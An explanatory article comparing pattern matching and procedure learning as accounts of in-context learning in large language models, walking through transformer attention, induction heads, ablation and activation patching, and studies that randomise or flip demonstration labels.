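# Pattern matching and procedure learning as explanations of in-context learning in large language models

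## What are the two explanations of in-context learning, and what does each predict?

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to do a task from examples or other information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to make those predictions good. Since the weights stay fixed during in-context learning, whatever the model gets from the examples must come from how it processes the prompt.

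Most studies use a prompt with a list of demonstrations, each an input with its answer, followed by a query, which is a new input with no answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives an example with invented labels. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labeled "bar", and a happy evening with old friends is labeled "foo". After a dozen demonstrations like these, the query is a remark about a place the speaker won't go back to, and the model answers "bar". Nothing in its training text tied "bar" to bad meals, so the connection must come from the prompt.

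Researchers have offered two broad explanations of how this works. In pattern matching, the model finds earlier text that resembles the query and reuses what followed it. In procedure learning, the model works out an operation or a series of steps from the demonstrations and applies it to the query. Both explanations predict "bar" here. Their predictions differ for inputs unlike the demonstrations, where a procedure still applies but there may be nothing to match. Which explanation is right therefore affects how far people can trust a model beyond the examples in its prompt.

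### Where the term comes from

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which also introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They described training as an outer loop, in which a model builds a broad set of skills, and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop, in which the model adapts those skills to a task as it reads a single prompt. Their "few-shot" condition gave the model as many demonstrations as would fit in its prompt, typically 10 to 100. Prompts can now be far longer, and "few-shot" now usually means a handful of demonstrations, while "many-shot" means dozens to thousands.

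Brown and colleagues used the word "learning", but in a footnote they left open whether the model learns a new task as it reads the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. Later in the paper they described a spectrum of possibilities, from demonstrations just like text in the training data, through a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, to a skill learned from scratch. They thought a model must have learned translation in training, and that word-scrambling puzzles were good candidates for a skill learned from scratch. In one such puzzle, GPT-3 could remove stray symbols from about 8% of test words when given only an instruction, and from about 67% when given 100 demonstrations. That gap shows that the demonstrations mattered, but not how the model used them.

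Later usage of "in-context learning" is looser. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term when a model appears to learn a new task, although the definition does not require it. Sewon Min, a researcher interviewed for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, would not use the word "learning" at all. Min argues that if learning means gaining an ability the model did not have before, it requires a change to the weights. The disagreement is partly about what "learning" means, but settling that would still leave open the question of what computation the model performs.

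### The parts of a transformer

The language models in these studies are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running total at the token's position. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it.

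Each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

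where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Because everything adds up, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed to an answer.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt, apart from the unlucky name.) To update position $i$, the head compares the query vector there with the key vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights with a function called the softmax:

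$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a matrix that writes the result into the residual stream. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head copies mostly from the first position and a little from the other two.

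Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is determined separately from what it copies. The match between query and key vectors determines the position, and the value vector determines the content. A head can therefore match on one property and copy another. For instance, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. A literal match like this would not work in the restaurant prompt, because the query repeats none of the earlier sentences. Gao and Gao describe heads there that match on the class of a sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, and copy its label. This is still pattern matching, but the resemblance is abstract rather than literal.

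At the last position, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often report the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, in natural-log units called nats. A margin of 2 nats means the correct answer is about seven times as probable as the alternative.

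### Ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence from inside models comes from two interventions. One is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and records what the model can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both versions are imprecise, since one component may carry the language of the prompt, its topic and the kind of answer it calls for, and ablation removes all of these together.

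Activation patching is more selective. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces one value, such as the output of a single layer, with the corresponding saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that value carries information about the landmark. The patch can't detect information the two prompts share, such as that they are in English or that a place should come next. The choice of prompts therefore determines what a patch can find, which matters a good deal when researchers report having located "the task" inside a model.

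The direction of the patch also matters. Copying values from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying them the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different answers. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, spoiling one has no effect, even though the behaviour depends on having at least one of them intact. If the behaviour requires both heads, restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

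Some models also have backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation measured only 30% of what the original head did. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was idle. Large drops can also mislead, because removing enough of any model will damage it, and Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of removing an equal number of random components. They also estimate that an identified circuit (a connected set of components) typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

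### The two explanations as claims

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, write in-context learning in a form that people on either side could accept:

$$y' = \mathrm{LLM}\big(x' \mid [(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)]\big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and answer of the $i$-th demonstration, $x'$ is the query, and $y'$ is the model's answer. Some prompts use chain-of-thought demonstrations, which include the reasoning steps $C_i$ as well as the answer. The model then writes its own steps, $C'$, before answering. In the formula, each demonstration then becomes a triple $(x_i, C_i, y_i)$, and the output becomes the pair $(C', y')$.

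The disagreement is about what goes on inside $\mathrm{LLM}(\cdot)$. In its simplest form, pattern matching amounts to

$$\hat y = \sum_i w(x',x_i)\, y_i ,$$

where the weight $w$ grows with the resemblance between the query and demonstration $i$. For labels or words, read the sum as a vote. The formula looks a lot like an attention head, and that is a large part of the explanation's appeal: transformers contain the necessary machinery in plain sight. The claim is false for a given task if the model keeps answering correctly when nothing earlier in the prompt resembles the query, or when the right answer could not have come from anything that followed a match.

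Procedure learning is the claim that the demonstrations determine a function $f$, which the model applies to a new input $x'$ to get $\hat y = f(x')$. Once the model has $f$, the distance between $x'$ and the demonstrated inputs $x_i$ should not matter. The claim fails if accuracy drops as inputs move away from the demonstrations, even though the model can carry out every step involved. It also fails if the answers stay the same when the demonstrated operation changes.

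Both explanations are claims about a particular model on a particular task. A model could match patterns when it labels restaurant reviews and follow a procedure when it does arithmetic, or it could do some of each on the same task, with the stronger signal determining its answer. Pattern matching becomes true by definition if any property counts as resemblance, including being an input to the same rule. To test it, an experimenter therefore has to specify beforehand which resemblance the model is supposed to use.

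### An invented example: reversing a word

In the following made-up prompt, the rule is to reverse the word and then double its last letter. The answers are what each method would produce, not the output of any model.

```
cat → tacc
dog → godd
pen →
```

Literal copying fails because "pen" has not appeared before, so there is no following token to copy. Copying from a similar example produces "tacc" or "godd", depending on whether "pen" is closer to "cat" or "dog" by whatever measure of similarity the model uses.

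A model might instead recognise a known task. Reversing words is a common puzzle, and the demonstrations look like it, so the model could run the reversal it learned in training and answer "nep". This is task recognition: the demonstrations identify a task already learned, including its format and its set of possible answers, and teach nothing about the mapping itself. The Gradient describes a formal version by Xie and colleagues, who treat the prompt as evidence about a hidden concept $\theta$:

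$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

With more demonstrations, the model concentrates probability on one concept and answers accordingly. In the word example, plain reversal does not quite fit the demonstrations, so a model that settles on it has treated the extra letter as noise.

Inferring the rule gives "nepp". In that case the model has learned the mapping from the demonstrations, which is task learning. But it could reach the answer through a function it infers as one piece, or in steps, first "nep" and then "nepp". Since the output is the same either way, telling them apart would require finding the intermediate "nep" inside the model or asking the model to write down its steps.

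A model could also arrive at "nepp" with a template of positions: write the third letter, the second, the first, and the first again. This template reproduces both demonstrations and works for every other three-letter word, but on "lamp" it gives "mall", while the rule gives "pmall". A correct answer on "pen" is therefore good evidence that the model isn't copying whole answers, but poor evidence that it has the general rule. Many real experiments have this problem. The demonstrations also fit rules nobody intended, such as doubling the last letter only when it is a consonant. Both this rule and the intended one give "nepp" for "pen", but for "ape" the intended rule gives "epaa" and the other gives "epa". A model that answers "epa" may have inferred a different procedure rather than failed to infer one.

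Wrong answers call for the same caution, because a model can infer the task from the demonstrations and still be unable to do it. None of the GPT-3 models that Brown and colleagues tested could reverse the letters of a word, and the largest scored 0.44% even with 100 demonstrations. They noted that each token covered a sizeable fraction of a word, so the model had to take tokens apart before it could rearrange the letters.

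Task recognition complicates the comparison between the two explanations. A model that recognises reversal and performs it executes a procedure, but it did not learn that procedure from the prompt. Evidence against copying is therefore not enough to show procedure learning. A fair test must also rule out recognition, usually by using a task that the training data is unlikely to contain.

### Learning a procedure and running a learning algorithm

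The claim that a model learns a procedure from the examples is easily confused with the claim that it runs a learning algorithm as it reads the prompt. The second claim is about the forward pass, the single sweep of computation from the input tokens to the next-token probabilities. The Gradient reports that Akyürek and colleagues studied this with linear regression, where each demonstration is a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i$ that depends linearly on it. They found that one-layer transformers approximate a single step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, and that larger ones match the exact regression solutions. The weights that gradient descent would adjust belong to a small regression problem, which the model solves within its activations without changing its own weights.

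A short derivation shows how close such an algorithm can come to pattern matching. Start a linear predictor $u \cdot x$ at $u = 0$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (u\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$. The new weights are $u = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

$$u \cdot x' = \eta \sum_i (x_i \cdot x')\, y_i .$$

This is a sum of the demonstrated answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Both "gradient descent" and "pattern matching" can describe this arithmetic.

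The difference lies in the weights. Suppose the demonstrations are $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, and the query is 3. With $\eta = 0.2$, the similarity weights are 0.6 and 1.2, and the prediction is $0.6 \times 2 + 1.2 \times 4 = 6$, which is correct and outside the range of the answers shown. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a single head that averaged the two answers directly would predict a value between 2 and 4. A full transformer has many heads and MLPs, so it doesn't have that limit. The explanations differ here in whether the prediction stays correct beyond the demonstrations, whatever the computation is called.

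Evidence that a model runs a learning algorithm in its forward pass does not by itself show that it learns procedures. Nearest-neighbour lookup, which returns the answer of the most similar stored example, is a standard learning algorithm, but a model that ran it would be a pattern matcher. Conversely, a model could infer a procedure such as "reverse, then double the last letter" by combining two skills from training, with nothing inside it that resembles gradient descent.

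### Tests that could separate them

The most direct test uses prompts where continuing the pattern of answers and doing the task give different outputs. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes eight simple tasks of this kind. In four of them, every demonstration has the same answer, but the query's correct answer is different. In the other four, the demonstrated answers form a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, and the query's correct answer breaks it.

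Randomising the labels destroys the mapping from inputs to labels but leaves the inputs, the label set and the format in place. Flipping them, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative", makes the prompt contradict the labels' ordinary meanings. These tests are good at detecting task recognition, which predicts that the model will answer as it did before the change. They are less useful for distinguishing pattern matching from procedure learning, because a model that copies the label of a similar review and a model that infers a reversed rule will both follow the flipped labels. Using unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" has the same limitation.

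Chung and colleagues call one explanation the retrieval hypothesis, in which extra demonstrations help because the model can find and reuse ones that resemble the query. If that is right, choosing the most similar demonstrations should work better than choosing dissimilar ones, and the advantage should grow with the number of demonstrations. Procedure learning does not predict this, since two geometry problems can share most of their wording and need different methods. However, Chung and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the questions alone, so their test would not detect a model that matched demonstrations by method.

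They also argue that if worked solutions act as lessons, their order should matter, because each one changes the state in which the model reads the next. This is the least decisive of the tests, since exact linear regression is a learning algorithm that gives the same result in any order, and a crude copier that favours recent text is sensitive to order without learning anything.

The table shows what each account predicts. Task recognition has its own column because several of the tests are more relevant to it than to either of the other accounts.

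| What the experimenter does | Pattern matching | Task recognition | Procedure learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answer out of the prompt | Accuracy falls; errors repeat demonstrated answers | Accuracy holds if the task is familiar from training | Accuracy holds, for new tasks too |
| Randomises the labels | Answers follow the nearest demonstrations, so accuracy falls towards chance | Little change | Accuracy falls towards chance, as there is no rule to find |
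| Flips the labels | Answers flip | Answers keep to the usual meaning | Answers flip |
| Replaces the steps in worked solutions but keeps the final answers | Written steps imitate the new ones; final answers change little if the match rests on the question | Little change while topic and format stay the same | The model follows the new steps, and its final answers change with them |
| Picks the most similar demonstrations | Accuracy rises, more so as their number grows | Little change once the task is clear | Gains only where similar questions need the same method |
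| Reorders the demonstrations | Little change, apart from any pull towards recent text | Little change once the task is clear | No change if the model fits one rule to the whole set; some change if each example builds on the last |
| Tests inputs unlike those shown | Accuracy falls with distance from the demonstrations | Accuracy holds within the familiar task | Accuracy holds as long as the model can carry out each step |
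| Removes induction heads | Large loss where the match is literal; less where other heads match on meaning | Little change if other components identify the task | Little change, unless these heads supply the material from which the model infers the rule |

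## How much can copying from earlier text explain?

Literal copying is the simplest kind of pattern matching, and induction heads are the components that do it. Researchers have traced how these heads work in small transformers, down to the individual weights. The claim that something like copying accounts for most in-context learning builds on that result but goes well beyond it.

### The induction circuit, token by token

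Suppose a text begins "Captain Zorblin laughed. Captain", and the model cuts it into these tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Captain | Zorb | lin | laughed | . | Captain |
| Record of the token before | none | Captain | Zorb | lin | laughed | . |

The model has to predict what follows position 6. The name is invented, so only the prompt can supply it. The token to copy is "Zorb" at position 2, and the token before it, rather than anything about "Zorb" itself, marks it as the right one.

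Two heads in different layers handle this. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token into the residual stream, which produces the bottom row of the table. In the later layer, the induction head's query vector at position 6 carries the current token, "Captain". Its key vectors carry the records in the bottom row rather than the tokens above them. The query matches the key at position 2, so the softmax puts most of the weight there. The value vector there carries "Zorb", so the head's output raises that token's logit. Once "Zorb" is at position 7, the same steps find the record "Zorb" at position 3 and copy "lin". The circuit can repeat a passage of any length this way, one token at a time.

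A single ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because the attention score between two positions depends only on what those two positions contain. Without the earlier head, position 2 contains no information about "Captain". The circuit also doesn't rely on a stored list of common word pairs, so it works on any tokens, including names, code and gibberish.

For that reason, researchers look for induction heads with random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that does both the attending and the copying on a repeated random sequence. Most later studies call a head an induction head because it scores well on a test like this, often on attention alone, rather than because anyone has traced its wiring.

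In a replication printed with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how complete the description is by replacing the heads' attention in two-layer models with idealised rules. An exact "look one token back" rule recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact one-token matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. So even in these tiny models, roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution came from something other than exact matching on one or two tokens.

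### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They did not measure it with demonstrations and queries. They used the fact that a model predicts tokens better when it has more text to go on, and compared the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

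$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

They trained or reused 34 transformers and followed this gap through training. In every model with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

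The models' errors also changed. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models were better after the transition at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They were worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Copying would explain this mistake, while a general improvement in using context would give no particular reason to expect it.

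Timing alone is weak evidence, however. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition might be the point at which models learn to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. They also thought it improbable that two sharp changes would coincide in so many models by chance. But *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and context size predict when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model. Models trained with similar settings should therefore go through the change at about the same point in training, so each one is not independent evidence against chance.

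Two interventions support a causal link in small models. The first was a change to the architecture that lets each key vector mix in the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer models then developed the gap that they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The second was ablation. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the gap disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads.

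They did not run ablations on their largest models, which went up to 13 billion weights. They were open about such limits and graded each of their six lines of argument by the kind of model it covered. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads produce the majority of in-context learning:

| Line of argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap and the induction heads appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
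| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads shrinks the gap | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights of small models show how the circuit works and could extend | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models behave like small ones on the same measurements | – | – | Analogy |

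Ablation evidence gets a lower grade in models with MLPs because the effects of removing heads no longer add up. In an attention-only model, the output is roughly the sum of the heads' contributions. With MLPs, removing a head may disturb a later layer that doesn't depend on that head's information. The weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, got a strong causal grade in small models both with and without MLPs. The evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large models is mostly correlation and extrapolation.

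### Fuzzy matching

Literal copying fails on prompts like the restaurant example, so a general account needs a looser rule. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain a fuzzy version of the circuit. It replaces the literal rule $A\,B \dots A \to B$ with $A^*B^* \dots A \to B$, where $A^*$ and $B^*$ only have to resemble $A$ and $B$, respectively, in the model's internal representation.

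They gave examples from a 13-billion-weight model. In one test, each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair, such as "April frog: 0" or "blue cherry: 3". At the colon of a new line, one head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines of the same type, compared with about a quarter if it had spread its attention evenly over all the numbers. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the new line but were of a different type. Another head attended to the English word whose French translation should come next. Both heads also passed the random-token test, so they were induction heads by the strict definition.

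An induction head can match different words because it compares whatever earlier layers have written into the residual stream. If those layers write "month" at both "April" and "June", the head will match them. Olsson and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis but could not trace the circuit in the large model they studied.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give a simpler kind of fuzziness an exact form. They studied sequences in which each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it, and proved that a two-layer induction circuit can compute a weighted vote. With equal weight on each of the $k$ positions, and leaving out a term for a special start-of-text token, the probability of a next token $m$ is

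$$p(m) = \frac{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}\,\mathbf{1}[x_s = m]}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}.$$

Here $s$ runs over earlier positions, $n_s$ counts how many of the $k$ tokens before $s$ agree with the $k$ most recent tokens, and $\mathbf{1}[x_s = m]$ is 1 if the token at $s$ is $m$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose $k=2$ and $\beta=2$, and that one earlier position matches both recent tokens and continues with X, five match one of them and continue with Y, and ten match neither and continue with Z. The model gives X about 54%, Y 36% and Z 10%. If $\beta$ rises to 4, X gets 91%, and as $\beta$ rises further, only exact matches count. Transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained on such sequences developed the attention patterns that the proof predicts. The formula accepts partial matches but still compares individual tokens literally, so matching "April" with "June" would need additional processing in earlier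 layers.

Olsson and colleagues' version broadens pattern matching much further, in two ways. First, most of the difficulty can lie in how earlier layers represent similarity. If a head matches "June lion" to "March fish", earlier layers have already classified both as a month and an animal, and the copying step doesn't explain how. Second, $B$ may differ from $B^*$. The translation head uses an English word to predict a French one, so the correct answer need not appear in the prompt. Keeping the answer out of the prompt is therefore a good test of literal copying but not of this version.

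Literal and abstract copying may use separate heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words and help with word-level translation, and that work in parallel with heads that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

### Longer and nested repeats

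Even when the match is literal, ordinary text is a problem for the basic circuit because a common token such as "the" is followed by many different tokens. Attending to all of them equally would give a poor prediction.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They arranged a few random tokens into fixed chunks, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cba*, and repeated the chunks in random order. After *c*, the next token is *a* in the second chunk but *b* in the third, so the correct prediction depends on the current chunk. In a harder version, the chunks formed larger repeating chunks. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone.

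Some induction heads in earlier layers attended to successors regardless of the chunk, while others in later layers learned over the course of the prompt to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and greatly reduced the largest model's, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

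To find where the later heads get their information, Saanum and colleagues also looked for heads whose output showed whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. They called these context-matching heads. One of them, in the 1.5-billion-weight model, looked like a plain previous-token head. When they removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the text, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right chunk. A chain of such heads can pass information forward from further and further back, which would let an induction head match on a long stretch of text.

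The result carries over to at least some English. One prompt mentioned the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It ended with the writer saying that seeing the Alamo made them realise how much they liked "San", and the model had to complete the city's name. An early induction head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while a later one attended more to "Antonio". Tests on 32 prompts showed the same difference. But in all these tasks the next token had already followed the current one somewhere in the prompt, so they show how much matching can do without testing whether a model can succeed without it. Saanum and colleagues say their circuit may not be powerful enough for puzzles that require inferring an abstract relation from a few examples.

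### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations on two models of a more useful size, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured accuracy on prompts with demonstrations. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over ordinary text. In Llama, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

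Their abstract tasks used the labels "Foo" and "Bar". In the Repetition task, a sequence like "Q A Q A" was labeled "Foo" and random letters were labeled "Bar". In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal had one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession had the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ten demonstrations. Random guessing would score 50.

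| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% with attention blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

The paper's headline figure of about 32% is the drop from 91.3 to 59.7 in percentage points, a very large effect for ten heads. General damage from removing heads explains part of the larger drop at 3%, since removing random heads lowered Llama's score on Repetition by 11.6 points, but a difference of 28 points remains. The word pairs are the better test of fuzzy matching, and the results there are more mixed. Removing the top 1% of heads did little harm with ten demonstrations but lowered Llama's score by 11 points with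 five.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much more accurate models were on language tasks with ten demonstrations than with none. When they removed the top 1% of induction heads from Llama, this benefit shrank by 63.8% for judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% when they removed random heads. For film-review sentiment it shrank by 113%, so the model did slightly worse with demonstrations than without. For hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones. They left out tasks where demonstrations had not helped the intact model, one for Llama and two for InternLM2.

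The column headed "attention blocked" reports a more selective experiment, an attention knockout. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. In most Llama tests this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more. The result shows that the heads matter because of where they attend, but it doesn't show that they select among the demonstrations by resemblance. Each label follows a colon, so at the final colon the knockout blocks attention to the labels of all the demonstrations. A model that used these heads to collect every label and then inferred a rule elsewhere would fail in the same way.

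The same difficulty affects the ablations. They show that the model needs these heads for the task, but not that the heads are sufficient, and Crosbie and Shutova note that their method cannot reveal whether other mechanisms contribute. Any model that learns from demonstrations has to read them first, so a procedure learner could depend on induction heads too. The harm from removing these heads may also be due to some property other than induction. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, kept the heads that carry function vectors, the internal summaries of a task discussed below, and found that removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones in models with more than a billion weights.

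### Better prediction along a text is a different thing

The argument from Olsson and colleagues' results to demonstrations and queries has a second gap. Their measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot accuracy improves a great deal with size, as Brown and colleagues had shown with GPT-3, so the two cannot measure the same ability. Yin and Steinhardt confirmed the difference by ablating attention heads. The heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy were generally not those that mattered most for the fall in loss.

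Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, separated copying from few-shot accuracy by changing what models learn. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. They trained one normally, and for the other they excluded from the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the text. In the example above, they would exclude the second "Zorb" after "Captain". About 32% of tokens were excluded, which gives some idea of how much of ordinary text can be predicted by copying.

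By the end of training, the second model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. After 5,000 steps, the normal model scored 93.7% at repetition, a model with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens left out scored 93.5%, and the model with copyable tokens left out scored 13.3%, so losing a third of the training signal does not explain the difference. The model with copyable tokens left out also never showed the sudden improvement in later-token prediction. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only at tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model showed no sudden change either.

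The copying-deprived model still had few-shot ability. On 34 tasks where the answer is not extracted from the input, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5% with five demonstrations, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When demonstrations that happened to have the same answer as the query were excluded, the normal model dropped to 15.1% and the copying-deprived model rose to 22.1%. Part of the normal model's score had therefore come from copying answers. The copying-deprived model's lead may partly reflect a tendency to avoid repetition, which helps when none of the answers in the prompt is correct for the query.

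This is strong evidence against literal copying as a general explanation, at least for simple tasks in small models. Accuracy was low throughout, and neither model got above about 6% on translation. Fuzzy matching is harder to rule out, because the training change discouraged only exact repeats, and the heads that copy whole words still developed. A stricter version of the change also discouraged near-repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89%, and the model trained this way still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly, again with matching answers excluded.

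Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse and mixed short snippets of copied random tokens into the training text. In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion weights, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot results hardly changed. The comparison is less clear at a billion weights, where the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function tasks but also had more heads with some induction activity, 12 against 6. Removing its strongest induction heads lowered its score on those tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4% for random heads. In the model trained on forward copying, the drop was 14.5%. Results from the small models were too noisy to support fine distinctions. For example, removing random heads from the smallest model trained on natural text alone raised its score by 17%.

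## Do demonstrations teach a mapping or only show which task is meant?

Copying and matching both rely on the answers in the prompt. But a model that uses demonstrations mainly to identify a task it already knows would still do well if those answers were wrong. Researchers have tested this by altering the labels, mostly in classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The first results suggested that the labels were almost irrelevant, but later work with larger models and finer measurements overturned much of that.

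### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the label of every demonstration with one drawn at random from the task's label set. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, 16 demonstrations per prompt, and six models with 0.8 billion to 175 billion weights. They ran each model with a direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and a channel method, which compares the probabilities of the input given each label. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

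When a task has two labels, a prompt with 16 randomly labeled demonstrations still has about eight correct ones. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations. On classification tasks, its performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

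Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but by at most 2 with the channel method, which does not produce labels. The demonstrations seemed to help mostly by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were allowed, which is the information required for task recognition. The scores of a vote among similar demonstrations would have fallen towards chance, so the simple form of pattern matching does not explain these results.

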